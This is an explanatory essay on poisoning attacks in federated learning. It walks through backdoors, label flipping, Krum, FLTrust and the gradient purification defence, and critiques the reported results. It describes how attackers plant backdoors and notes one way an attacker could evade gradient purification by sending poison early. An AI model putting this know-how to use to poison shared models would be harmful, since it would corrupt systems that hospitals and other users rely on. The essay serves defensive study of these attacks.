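# Useful knowledge in poisoned federated learning updates, and whether it can be kept while the harm is removed

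## How federated learning works and what a poisoned update can contain

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines these changes, sends out the updated model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, where the photos people take and the messages they type make good training data but are often too private to upload.

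The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether the data is sound. A client can train on corrupted data or send back an update it made up. Discarding everything that client sends removes the harm, but if the client has the only scans of a rare disease, it also removes what the model could learn from them.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues call their algorithm federated averaging. At the start of a round the server picks a set $S$ of clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w$. Client $k$ trains on its $n_k$ local examples, usually for several steps, and ends up with parameters $w_k$. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, write the average as a sum of changes:

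$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,(w_k - w), \qquad n_S = \sum_{k \in S} n_k$$

The term $w_k - w$ is the client's update.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients train it. Client A has 100 examples and finishes with the parameter at 2.4, client B has 300 and finishes at 1.8, and client C has 600 and finishes at 2.1. Their updates are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1, and their weights, which are their shares of the examples, are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.04, so the parameter in the next model is 2.04. Real models have thousands to billions of parameters, and the server does this calculation for each one.

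A gradient is the direction in which a model's error rises fastest, and training moves the model the opposite way. If every client takes one step of gradient descent, averaging their models is equivalent to averaging their gradients. This is no longer true when clients take several local steps, but the word "update" is usually used in both cases.

Client A pulled up and client B pulled down, though neither did anything wrong. McMahan and colleagues expected this, because the photos on one person's phone are not a representative sample of everyone's. Such data is usually called non-IID, or heterogeneous. It hampers any defence that looks for odd updates, because honest clients send them too.

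### Training without a server

In decentralised federated learning there is no server, and each client does its own averaging over the clients it is connected to. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Purification*, give the standard rule, in which client $i$ computes

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\bigl(\theta_j^t - \lambda \nabla L_j(\theta_j^t)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_j^t$ is neighbour $j$'s model at round $t$, $\nabla L_j$ is the gradient on that neighbour's data, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight client $i$ gives to neighbour $j$. Client $i$ counts as its own neighbour and gives zero weight to clients it has no link to.

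One set-up in *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) arranges six nodes in a ring, and each node gives a weight of one third to its own model and to each of its two neighbours' models. If a parameter is 2.4 in a node's own model and 1.8 and 2.1 in its neighbours' models, its new value is 2.1. According to the survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), both the convergence of training and the accuracy of the model depend on the network's layout. The layout also affects how fast poison spreads. In the six-node ring, a bad model reaches two neighbours in the first exchange. Honest nodes then pass its influence on, to the next two nodes in the second exchange and to the node on the far side in the third.

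### How a client can do harm

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides poisoning by what the attacker corrupts. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data but trains as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes directly with the training or the update, for example by multiplying the update until it outweighs everyone else's. Some attackers only want to make the model worse overall. Others want a model that makes specific mistakes but otherwise works well, as *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes.

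Label flipping changes the labels but not the inputs, so that pictures of a 1 are labelled 7. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs, while it works normally on others. Often those inputs contain a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels added to the picture. Some backdoors need no trigger and respond to a natural kind of input. Wang and colleagues mention an image classifier that mistakes green cars for frogs.

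A backdoor can be hard to detect from a model's accuracy on ordinary data. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a sketch-recognition model across ten clients, starting from a model that was already accurate and retraining only its last layer. Three of the clients added a white 32-pixel pattern to a fifth of their training images and relabelled those images "donut". After 50 rounds, the model classified 21.9% of sketches of other objects as donuts when they carried the pattern. Its accuracy on clean sketches was 97.34%, compared with 97.64% in the run without an attack.

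### Krum and the rejection of whole updates

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single attacker who knows the other updates can force a plain average to any value. In the example above, client A has only a tenth of the weight, but it can push the next parameter to 5.0 by reporting 32 instead of 2.4, since 0.1 × 32 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 5.0.

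Their alternative, Krum, selects one update and discards the others. Suppose there are $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious. For each update, Krum finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. It then selects the update with the lowest total. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so tolerating one attacker requires at least five clients.

Say five clients send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 6.0, and $f = 1$. Each score then uses the two nearest neighbours:

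| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 | 0.09 + 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 6.0 | 19.36 + 22.09 | 41.45 |

Krum returns 1.1. The plain average would have been 2.2.

Using one update out of five wastes a lot of honest clients' work, so practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 4$, it keeps everything except 6.0 and returns 1.25. The version that Blanchard and colleagues sketched picks the lowest-scoring update, removes it from the pool and repeats the process on the rest. Multi-Krum had been used for years before Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust.

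These rules accept or reject each update as a whole. If the malicious client that sent 6.0 had also trained its model to recognise a rare class, rejecting its update would discard all of that useful knowledge.

The theory also defines success as staying close to the average of the honest updates. Bareilles and colleagues measure an aggregation rule by how far its output can stray from that average, relative to how much the honest updates differ among themselves. They prove that for any rule, with $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, the worst-case ratio of squared distance to honest variance is at least $f/(n-2f)$, or one third when two of ten clients are attackers. So the more the honest clients differ, the more room an attacker has. Because a perfect score requires matching the honest average exactly, a rule that kept an attacker's knowledge of a rare class would score worse for doing so.

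Krum's original guarantee also assumes that honest clients are all estimating the same gradient, with their estimates differing only by random noise. That assumption fails when clients' data is heterogeneous, and Wang and colleagues warn that this kind of filtering also removes honest clients whose data is unusual.

### The mixture inside one update

An attacker rarely sends pure poison. Li and colleagues describe the attacker's gradient as a blend, which with $p$ for the malicious share reads

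$$g = (1-p)\,g_{\text{honest}} + p\,g_{\text{malicious}}$$

At $p = 0$ the client is honest, and at $p = 1$ the update is all attack. A larger $p$ makes the update more damaging and easier to detect.

The formula also applies to an attacker who corrupts only the data and doesn't alter the gradient directly. If a fifth of a client's examples are poisoned, its average gradient is four fifths of the average over the clean examples plus one fifth of the average over the poisoned ones. This holds exactly for a single training step. Over several steps, the two parts affect each other, because each poisoned step changes the model on which the next clean step is computed.

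The server receives only $g$, so it cannot recover the honest and malicious parts from the update alone. Suppose a two-parameter update arrives as (0.6, 0.2). It could be an honest gradient of (0.75, 0) mixed with a malicious one of (0, 1) at $p = 0.2$, or (0.5, 0.5) mixed with (1, −1) at the same $p$. It could also be entirely honest. For any guess at the honest part and any $p$ above zero, some malicious part would produce the same update. For a model with $d$ parameters, the server knows $d$ numbers but has $2d + 1$ unknowns, which are the $d$ values in each part and $p$. Any method that separates the two parts therefore needs something from outside the update, such as trusted data, a record of earlier rounds, or an assumption about what harm looks like.

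Trusted data offers a limited defence against poisoned updates. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust, in which the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches. Malicious clients scored lower on average, at 0.16 to 0.29 against 0.38 to 0.43 for honest ones. No client scored zero, because most of the attackers' data was clean and most of each update still agreed with the trusted direction. With three of the ten clients malicious, the defence cut the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8%, but it did this by reducing the weight of the attackers' whole updates, including the useful part. The server's clean dataset also contained a hundred sketches of every class, and a server that already has clean examples of the rare class would have little need for the attacker's.

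Updates leak some information about the data behind them. In the same work, Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered all five labels in one client's batch from its update, although this took a carefully tuned setting (a simpler rule got four). Many systems, however, use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. From the sum over five or ten clients, their method accounted for 75% of the labels, less than the 80% that guessing an equal number for every class would have scored. It did better at identifying which classes were present. Even perfect recovery would reveal only the labels the client used in training, so if the client had labelled its sevens as ones, the server would recover "one".

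### An exclusive class, rightly or wrongly labelled

Three situations look similar from the server's side but need different remedies. Suppose a model is learning to recognize handwritten digits, and only one client has any sevens.

That client may be honest, and its update may look unusual only because sevens are rare in the other clients' data. If so, a defence that rejects the update makes a mistake. The update has no poisoned part to separate out ($p$ is zero), so a better detector would fix the problem.

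Or the client may be an attacker that labels its sevens correctly but corrupts other data, perhaps by swapping the labels of sixes and nines. In a similar example from Li and colleagues, the benign clients hold the digits 0 to 5, and the malicious client holds mislabelled 6s and 9s along with correctly labelled 7s and 8s. Even a perfect detector, which rightly excludes the malicious client, also discards that client's correct knowledge of sevens. Separating the good from the bad could have its full benefit here, because the correct knowledge did enter the update.

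The attacker may also mislabel the sevens themselves as ones. Then nobody in the federation has a correctly labelled seven, and cleaning cannot recover the right label. A network trained on sevens under any label may still have learned useful features of their shape, which someone with a few correctly labelled sevens could later build on.

Label flipping is also more effective when the attacker is the only client with examples of the class. Perifanis and Pavlidis had malicious clients relabel circles as donuts, and the outcome depended on how much of the circle data they held. When five of the ten clients were malicious and together held 21.4% of the circles, the error rate did not rise above its background level of 0.6%. Three malicious clients with 64.3% of the circles caused 12.6% of test circles to be misclassified. When all ten clients were malicious and every circle was mislabeled,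 the figure was 97.8%. That last run is not a clean test of a lone attacker, but the same reasoning applies. Other clients' correctly labeled circles counteract the false labels, and there are no such examples when the attacker holds the whole class.

### What counts as beneficial, and how to test for it

Li and colleagues call the knowledge worth keeping a beneficial component. They define it as generalisable knowledge that is relevant to the shared task and that a malicious client contributes but no benign client has. For example, knowledge from an attacker's correctly labelled sevens qualifies if no benign client has sevens. An honest client's knowledge of sevens does not qualify, however valuable it is, nor does an attacker's knowledge of digits that benign clients also have.

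They also write that malicious components are "typically brittle, non-generalizable patterns", and that further training on clean gradients should remove them while preserving or even strengthening the beneficial ones. Their gradient purification method relies on this.

Evidence matters here because harmful behaviour can also follow general, regular patterns. A backdoor trigger can generalise in the everyday sense: the 32-pixel pattern worked on sketches that no client had trained on. A backdoor that responds to green cars depends on real features of green cars, and "every seven is a one" is a very regular pattern for a network to learn.

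Benign training should also wash out the useful knowledge of the exclusive class, because by definition the benign clients' data does not support that class. Under the usual training loss for classifiers, each example raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of all the others. If no benign client has a seven, every example they train on lowers the score for "seven". The effect is slight when the model already gives "seven" a low probability for that image, so the knowledge may last a good while, but nothing in benign training restores it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the harm fades faster than the knowledge.

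A fair test must measure accuracy on the exclusive class separately, because overall accuracy can hide a large loss there. When the sketch model began misclassifying nearly all circles, its overall accuracy fell by only 9.7 points, because circles made up a tenth of the test set. The test must also measure accuracy on all the other classes, since a model that answers "seven" to everything gets every seven right.

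The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. It means little without the same rate for an unattacked model, which sometimes gives that answer by mistake. For the donut backdoor, that background rate was 0.42%.

All of these figures need comparing with the attacker-excluded baseline, a model that the benign clients train alone from the start. Li and colleagues call it "Upper", because a defence that detects attackers, excludes them and restarts can at best equal it. The baseline should score close to zero on an exclusive class, so almost any success there counts as a gain. It may be hard to match on the other classes, and a method that falls short of it there has given up accuracy on those classes to gain it on the exclusive one.

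When an exclusive class is mislabelled, the accuracy on that class and the attack success rate are measured on the same test images. If sevens are labelled as ones, for example, every seven that the model classifies as a one lowers the accuracy on sevens and raises the attack success rate. A defence can reduce the attack success rate to zero by making the model classify sevens as fours, but the accuracy on sevens will still be zero.

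## A digit known only to the attacker: the gradient purification experiment

Li and colleagues tested their defence, gradient purification (GPD), against an attacker that was the only participant with examples of handwritten ones. The attacker labelled the ones correctly and poisoned its other data. GPD excludes the attacker partway through training but keeps the model that the attacker helped to train. The finished model recognised 28.35% of ones, while a model trained without the attacker recognised none. However, the GPD model was somewhat less accurate on the other digits and had a slightly higher attack success rate.

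### Gradient tracking

GPD is a defence for decentralised federated learning, and it builds on an older technique called gradient tracking.

In ordinary decentralised training, each client steps along its own gradient. If one client has only twos and threes and another has only eights and nines, those gradients point in quite different directions. Gradient tracking gives each client a running estimate of the whole group's gradient to follow instead. Li and colleagues call this estimate the gradient tracking variable, $\gamma_i^t$ for client $i$ at round $t$. It starts out equal to the client's own gradient, and from then on the client applies two rules:

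$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_j a_{ij}^t\,(\theta_j^t - \lambda\gamma_j^t)$$

$$\gamma_i^{t+1} = \sum_j a_{ij}^t\,\gamma_j^t + \nabla L_i(\theta_i^{t+1}) - \nabla L_i(\theta_i^t)$$

The first is the usual averaging step with $\gamma$ in place of the gradient. In the second, the client averages its neighbours' estimates with its own and adds the change in its own gradient since the last round.

For example, two honest clients, A and B, might each give equal weight to their own estimate and the other's. If their gradients for some parameter start at 0.3 and 0.6, averaging brings both estimates to 0.45. If A's gradient meanwhile falls to 0.2 and B's to 0.4, the new estimates are 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 and 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. These add up to 0.6, the sum of the two current gradients. The sums match in every round, provided that the weights each client receives from the group add up to one. Repeated averaging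 also brings the individual estimates closer together.

The same bookkeeping helps an attacker, because clients only add changes to the estimates, so a false amount stays in them until someone removes it.

The attackers in these experiments average honestly and tamper only with their own gradient. A client's parameters and its tracking variable depend on each other, so an attacker who altered both arbitrarily would leave a mismatch that neighbours could notice.

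### A separate record for each neighbour

What Li and colleagues add is a record, for each neighbour, of everything that neighbour has contributed so far. Client $i$'s recording variable for neighbour $j$ is the running sum

$$\beta_{ij}^t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t} a_{ij}^\tau\,\gamma_j^\tau$$

The client then computes its next tracking variable from these records:

$$\gamma_i^{t+1} = \nabla L_i(\theta_i^{t+1}) + \sum_j \mathrm{sgn}(a_{ij}^t)\,\beta_{ij}^t - \sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\gamma_i^\tau$$

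Here $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 while neighbour $j$ has any weight and 0 once it has none. While every neighbour has some weight, this formula gives the same values as the ordinary tracking rule. But it has a separate term for each neighbour, so a client can remove one neighbour's whole history by dropping that term.

Suppose an attacker, M, joins A and B, and every weight is one third. In the first round the tracking variables are 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 3.0 for M. Client A therefore records 0.1 from itself, 0.2 from B and 1.0 from M. If the parameter starts at 1.0 in all three models and the step size is 0.1, A's parameter moves to 1.0 − 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.87.

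Suppose A excludes M immediately (in practice this takes several rounds). A's next tracking variable is its new gradient, plus the 0.3 it recorded from itself and B, minus its own earlier 0.3, which leaves just the new gradient. If A had kept M's record, the tracking variable would have included an extra 1.0.

But A's parameter is still 0.87. Without M's gradient it would have been 0.97, and A even has the figure it needs for the correction, because the step size times M's record is 0.1. GPD doesn't make that correction. After several rounds it would no longer be exact anyway, since every later gradient depends on parameters that M had already moved. More to the point, M's record mixes everything M sent, so subtracting it would take out the correct knowledge along with the poison. (Removing a client's influence from the parameters is the business of federated unlearning.)

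The name "gradient purification" is a little misleading, because a client never splits an update into a good part and a bad part. It deletes an attacker's entire record from the gradients but leaves the attacker's entire contribution, both useful and harmful, in the parameters. Only the honest clients' later training could separate the useful from the harmful.

The records need no extra communication, and Li and colleagues describe their memory use as minimal. But each record is as large as the model, so a client in a fully connected group of ten stores ten records. These take up little memory for a small digit classifier but far more for a model with billions of parameters.

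### How a neighbour loses its weight

None of this helps unless clients can tell who the attacker is. In each round, a client measures the Euclidean distance between its own tracking variable and each neighbour's, and turns the distances into consistency scores that add up to one. A neighbour's new weight is halfway between its old weight and its score:

$$a_{ij}^{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{ij}^t + s_{ij}^t)$$

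Once a neighbour's weight drops below a tenth of the normal weight, the client sets it to zero and drops that neighbour's record.

In a fully connected group of five, the normal weight is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.02. A neighbour that scores zero every round goes from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and then 0.0125, so it is excluded after four rounds. An honest client that scores zero once falls only to 0.1, and a normal score in the next round raises it to 0.15. This tolerance matters when honest clients hold different classes, because their gradients are bound to look odd at first.

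It also lets an attacker keep a small weight indefinitely by staying just close enough to its neighbours, and the attacker's record then stays in their gradients. If a neighbour's score stays constant, its weight gradually approaches that score. With a constant score of 0.01, the weight falls below the threshold after five rounds, but with 0.03 it never does.

The first version of the paper had no such threshold. A client dropped a neighbour only when its weight reached zero, but repeated halving never quite brings a weight to zero. Li and colleagues also wrote the formula with the distance itself as the score, which, taken literally, would give more weight to neighbours that disagree more. This was presumably a writing error, since the accompanying text describes the opposite.

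### The test with zeros and ones

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues divided it among five clients so that only the attacker had zeros and ones. The four honest clients had digits 2 to 9. The attacker put a backdoor in its zeros and left its ones clean.

With no defence, the model classified 99.48% of ones correctly and the attack succeeded 97.23% of the time. The attacker's updates therefore taught the model to recognise ones but also installed the backdoor. The attacker-excluded baseline recognised no ones, as expected, and had a background attack success rate of 5.05%.

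GPD classified 28.35% of ones correctly, up from a background of 0%, and raised the attack success rate by 3.27 points over the background, to 8.32%. This is evidence that excluding an attacker need not mean losing everything it knew, but the accuracy is still far below 99.48%. A model that misses seven in ten cases of a rare disease would be of little use to a hospital, except perhaps as a starting point for further training.

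The overall accuracy is less flattering. GPD scored 75.43% against 73.99% for the baseline, a gain of 1.44 points. But ones make up 1,135 of the 10,000 test images, so getting 28.35% of them right should have added 3.2 points. The rest must have gone missing among the other digits:

| Test images classified correctly | GPD | Attacker-excluded baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ones (of 1,135) | 322 | 0 |
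| All other digits (of 8,865) | 7,221 | 7,399 |
| Total (of 10,000) | 7,543 | 7,399 |

GPD classified about 322 more ones correctly than the baseline did, but about 178 fewer images of other digits. The baseline had no zeros to learn from either, so it presumably got all 980 wrong, which puts its accuracy on digits 2 to 9 at 93.8%. GPD's accuracy on those eight digits was 91.6% if it also missed every zero, and lower if it recognised some.

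Some of the lost images may be sevens or fours that the model now classifies as ones, a mistake the baseline rarely makes because it has learned never to predict "one". Leftover poison in the parameters could also be responsible for some of the losses. Whatever the cause, the model partly learned to recognize the attacker's digit but became slightly less accurate on the honest clients' own digits.

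The detector probably did not exclude an honest client. Every client in this test held digits that no other client had, so a detector that penalizes unusual gradients might easily have done so. Excluding a client early would most likely have removed much of the model's accuracy on that client's digits, and a drop of about two points is too small to make that likely.

### The wider comparison

Li and colleagues also tested GPD on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and 20Newsgroups (online discussion posts sorted by topic). By default they used ten clients, two of them malicious, and trained for 50 rounds. They tried six attacks, including backdoors with one-pixel and nine-pixel triggers, and three attacks in which the attacker can see the honest clients' parameters.

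Li and colleagues compared GPD with four other defences. LDP adds random noise everywhere to hide the attacker's influence, while WBC adds it only to the parameters that the attack affects most. Lead adds a regularisation term to the training loss, and Byz filters out dissimilar gradients in every round. GPD had higher test accuracy than all four, and the gap was widest when no two clients shared a class. They attribute this to the noise and regularisation, which disrupt gradient tracking where clients need it most.

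All the methods used the same detection algorithm, and their backdoor success rates were similar. Li and colleagues explain that this rate mainly reflects how well the detector works. The low rates in these tests therefore result mostly from excluding attackers early, and they provide little evidence about whether later training can purge a backdoor from the parameters. GPD did have a clear advantage against an attack that mislabels a single image, because detection takes longer there and the other defences cannot delete what the attacker contributed in the meantime.

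None of the other four defences tries to keep an attacker's knowledge, so the more relevant comparison is with the attacker-excluded baseline. Across five settings, GPD beat the baseline in three and lost in two, by about a point or less. Li and colleagues write that GPD is consistently the most accurate method, which these results don't support. It would be fairer to say that GPD is about as good as excluding the attacker from the start. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues advertised gains of up to 8% over the baseline, but that figure is the best case from many combinations of attack and data, so it gives little idea of the typical gain.

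Differences this small are hard to interpret without repeated runs, and Li and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. With 10,000 test images, sampling of the images alone gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for an accuracy near 75%. Random starting parameters and the order of the training data add an unknown amount. The gain on ones is far too large to be explained by test-image sampling, which gives a standard error of only about 1.3 points for that digit. But accuracy on ones could still have ended at 15% or 45% in another training run.

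Nobody seems to have checked this result. Li and colleagues published the final version of the paper in *Frontiers of Computer Science*, and in April 2026 the journal's page still listed no citations. The first version mentions open-source code on GitHub, so replicating the experiment should not be especially difficult.

### Why honest training works against an absent class

Li and colleagues may be right that clean training preserves or even strengthens the general features the attacker contributed, such as the ability to detect a vertical stroke, because honest clients' fours and sevens contain vertical strokes too. But the training loss weakens the link between those features and the answer "one".

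A classifier's last layer gives each image one score per class. If $h$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from an image, the score for class $c$ is $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is that class's set of weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss for an image whose true class is $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to $y$:

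$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score for class $c$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = \begin{cases} p_c - 1 & \text{if } c = y \\ p_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If no honest client has an image of a one, only the second case applies to the class "one". The gradient for that class's score equals its predicted probability, which is always positive, so every image from an honest client pushes the score down.

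For example, if a model gives an image of a seven scores of 2 for "seven", 1 for "nine" and 0 for "one", and we ignore the other classes, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gradients on the three scores are then −0.335, +0.245 and +0.090, and a step of size 0.1 would lower the score for "one" by 0.009. If the model had given "one" a probability of 0.001, the step would have lowered that score by only 0.0001.

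Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, derive the same result for the weights. Normally two forces act on $w_c$: examples of class $c$ pull it towards their features, and all other examples push it away from theirs. For a class that is missing from a client's data, the pull disappears and the update is just

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c - \eta \sum_i p_{i,c}\,h_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $i$ runs over the client's examples. They conclude that the weights for missing classes become less and less accurate as local training goes on.

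For a genuine image of a one, with features $h^*$, the score for "one" changes by $-\eta\sum_i p_{i,c}\,(h_i \cdot h^*)$. The drop is small if the model is already confident that the honest images are not ones, or if their features have little in common with those of a one. Many networks use an activation function (ReLU) whose output is never negative, so the overlap $h_i \cdot h^*$ cannot be negative either. No honest image can then raise the score through the weights for "one", and at best the attacker's knowledge is preserved. The weights for "seven" also keep moving towards the features of sevens, many of which a one shares, so a one can end up classified as a seven even if its score for "one" hardly changes.

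*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) measured the accuracy of five clients on each CIFAR-10 class before and after they trained on their own data. All five started from the same shared model, taken after 400 rounds. Local training reduced accuracy almost to zero on the classes a client lacked and raised it above the shared model's on the client's most common classes. *Learning Critically* (2025) also reports that local training on heterogeneous data tends to make models forget what the shared model had learned.

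In ordinary federated learning the damage is temporary, because the next round of averaging includes clients that have the missing classes. After GPD excludes the attacker, no remaining client has examples of the digit one, so nothing repairs the loss. It is therefore surprising that accuracy on ones was still 28.35% at the end. The run may have been too short to erase what the model had learned, since 50 rounds is the default and each round involves one local pass over the data. It is unknown whether accuracy would stay at that level after 500 rounds.

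Some evidence suggests that a departed client's influence can last. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a simulation with 500 clients in which one client left at round 50 of 100. In every later round that was tracked, the shared model did better on that client's training data than a model retrained without the client. But the clients in this simulation had similar data, and the others kept training on the same classes. A class held by only one client would get no further training after that client left.

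Researchers have found ways to protect missing classes during local training. The *MAP* method uses a "restricted softmax", which limits how far a client can move the weights of classes missing from its data. *FlashbackCL* (2026) describes another method, FedNTD, which penalises a client's model for drifting from the shared model's predictions on classes other than the true one. Either could in principle be added to GPD to keep more of what the model learned about ones. But the honest clients' data has no zeros either, so limiting changes to missing classes would also protect whatever the attacker taught the model about zeros, and penalising departures from a poisoned model's predictions could help preserve the poison.

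### What the convergence theorem covers

Li and colleagues support GPD with a theorem about the gradients after exclusion. Once every honest client has zeroed the attackers' records, the honest clients' tracking variables add up to the sum of their current gradients:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{b} \gamma_i^t = \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L_i(\theta_i^t)$$

where $b$ is the number of honest clients. The update rule also becomes ordinary gradient tracking among those clients. From then on, training should proceed as if the attackers had never taken part, except that it starts from parameters the attackers have influenced.

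The theorem does not address retention. It contains no quantity for the attacker's knowledge, and it would hold even if the model forgot all of that knowledge within a round of exclusion. For retention, Li and colleagues offer a diagram and an informal argument. They compare the poisoned parameters to a different random starting point and argue that accurate gradients will still lead from there to an optimum, possibly a better one.

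Convergence and retention conflict in this argument. If the honest clients' loss had a single minimum, training would reach it from any starting point, and the model would lose its knowledge of ones along with the backdoor. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the starting point can make a lasting difference and knowledge of ones may survive, but so may the backdoor. The theorem gives no reason to expect honest training to remove the backdoor and keep the knowledge.

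The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the honest clients' weights add up to one in every round, including the early rounds when the attacker still had some weight. In the example with A, B and M, the honest weights added up to two thirds in the first round. After both honest clients drop M's record, A's tracking variable equals its new gradient, but B's equals its new gradient plus 0.3 minus 0.6. Together, the two variables fall short of the true sum of the new gradients by 0.3. With weights of one half each, the shortfall would have been zero.

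Under the printed update rule, this shortfall persists unchanged in later rounds. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. GPD's overall accuracy stays close to the baseline's, so the damage can't usually be large, although it might explain some of the 178 lost images.

### Detection speed and retention

An attacker can influence the model only while its updates still have weight in the aggregation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detecting an attacker quickly therefore limits the harm but leaves little time for the model to learn anything useful from the attacker's updates.

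The weights indicate how short the window can be. In a group of five, an attacker that scores zero in every round has weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 before it is excluded, which total 0.375. Without the defence, its weights would total 10 over 50 rounds. The excluded attacker thus has less than 4% of that influence, mostly in the first two rounds, when the model has barely started to learn.

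The attacker also becomes harder to detect the longer it goes undetected, because each client judges its neighbours against its own tracking variable, which the attacker is distorting. In the earlier example, one round with M's record still in place raised A's estimate by 1.0, bringing it closer to M's. Li and colleagues warn that if this continues for long, clients may start to exclude honest neighbours.

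In the digit test, excluding the attacker from the start gave 0% accuracy on ones and a 5.05% attack success rate, while never excluding it gave 99.48% and 97.23%. If attack success rose linearly with accuracy on ones between these two results, GPD's 28.35% accuracy would have come with an attack success rate of about 31%. The actual rate was 8.32%, so GPD partly separated the useful knowledge from the harm.

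Li and colleagues give one possible reason, that honest training erases the backdoor faster than it erases what the model learned about ones. Or the model may learn to recognise ones within the first few rounds and take longer to learn the backdoor, so that most of the harm never entered the model. The final figures fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require accuracy on ones and attack success at the moment of exclusion and in each round afterwards. *FlashbackCL* describes a measure that would suit the accuracy part. It adds up only the falls in each class's accuracy from one round to the next, so gains on other digits cannot hide a loss on ones.

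The difference matters for security. If honest training removes backdoors faster, GPD should work against a range of attackers. If GPD only benefits from a backdoor that is slow to learn, an attacker could evade it by sending the poison first and the clean examples later. The model would then learn the backdoor before the weights fell, and the attacker would be gone before it sent anything useful.

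## Rare aeroplanes held by both an attacker and honest clients

In the gradient purification experiment, only the attacker had images of the digit 1. In 2020, Wang and colleagues studied a less extreme case, in which some honest clients hold the same kind of rare image as the attacker, in this case Southwest Airlines planes. The attacker labels the planes "truck", and the honest clients label them correctly. The correct labels weakened the backdoor, but in a further test Krum rejected both the attacker and the honest clients that had such planes.

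### Edge-case backdoors

Wang and colleagues wanted backdoors that honest training would leave alone, so they looked for inputs that honest clients seldom have. They call a set of labelled examples a $p$-edge-case set if every input $x$ in it satisfies

$$P_X(x) \le p$$

where $P_X$ is the distribution that inputs come from and $p$ is small but greater than zero. The condition leaves the labels open, so a correctly labelled photo of a rare plane is as much an edge case as a mislabelled one. They rule out $p = 0$ because inputs that never occur naturally are easier to detect than inputs that are merely rare.

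Any single photo is extremely improbable, so the paper measures how unusual an image is from the features that a trained network extracts. By that measure, handwritten digits from old Swedish church records were far less probable than ordinary MNIST digits. One of the paper's backdoors makes the model label sevens from those records as ones.

The aeroplane experiment has 200 clients, ten of which train in each round. CIFAR-10 has a class for aeroplanes but contains no Southwest Airlines planes. Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photos of Southwest planes, set 49 aside for testing and added rotated copies, which gave 784 training images and 196 test images. The attacker mixes its mislabelled planes with correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images.

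The attacker therefore has nothing that Li, Miao and colleagues would call a beneficial component. Its ordinary images resemble everyone else's, and its aeroplane images train the model to give the wrong answer. The rare knowledge worth keeping here is in the honest clients' updates.

### Sharing out the planes

Wang and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on the attacker alone holding the rare examples. They gave the attacker 100%, 50% or 10% of them and gave the rest, correctly labelled, to honest clients. They ran this test on the aeroplane task and four others, including sentiment analysis and next-word prediction. In all five, the attack grew weaker as honest clients held more of the examples, though it was still fairly strong with an even split. Wang and colleagues think that honest training on the same kind of input erases the backdoor.

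Part of the effect may come from the attacker having fewer poisoned planes. Cutting its share from 100% to 10% reduces its supply from 784 to about 78, and Wang and colleagues found separately that an attack does poorly when the attacker's data mix contains too few poisoned examples. They could have checked this with a run in which the attacker had 78 planes and nobody had the others.

The next-word task is a cleaner test. In it, the attacker teaches the model to complete sentences about Athens negatively. Wang and colleagues distributed 40,000 or 72,000 copies of a positive version among the 80,000 clients, apparently without taking any examples from the attacker, and the attack still weakened.

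### Krum and the honest plane holders

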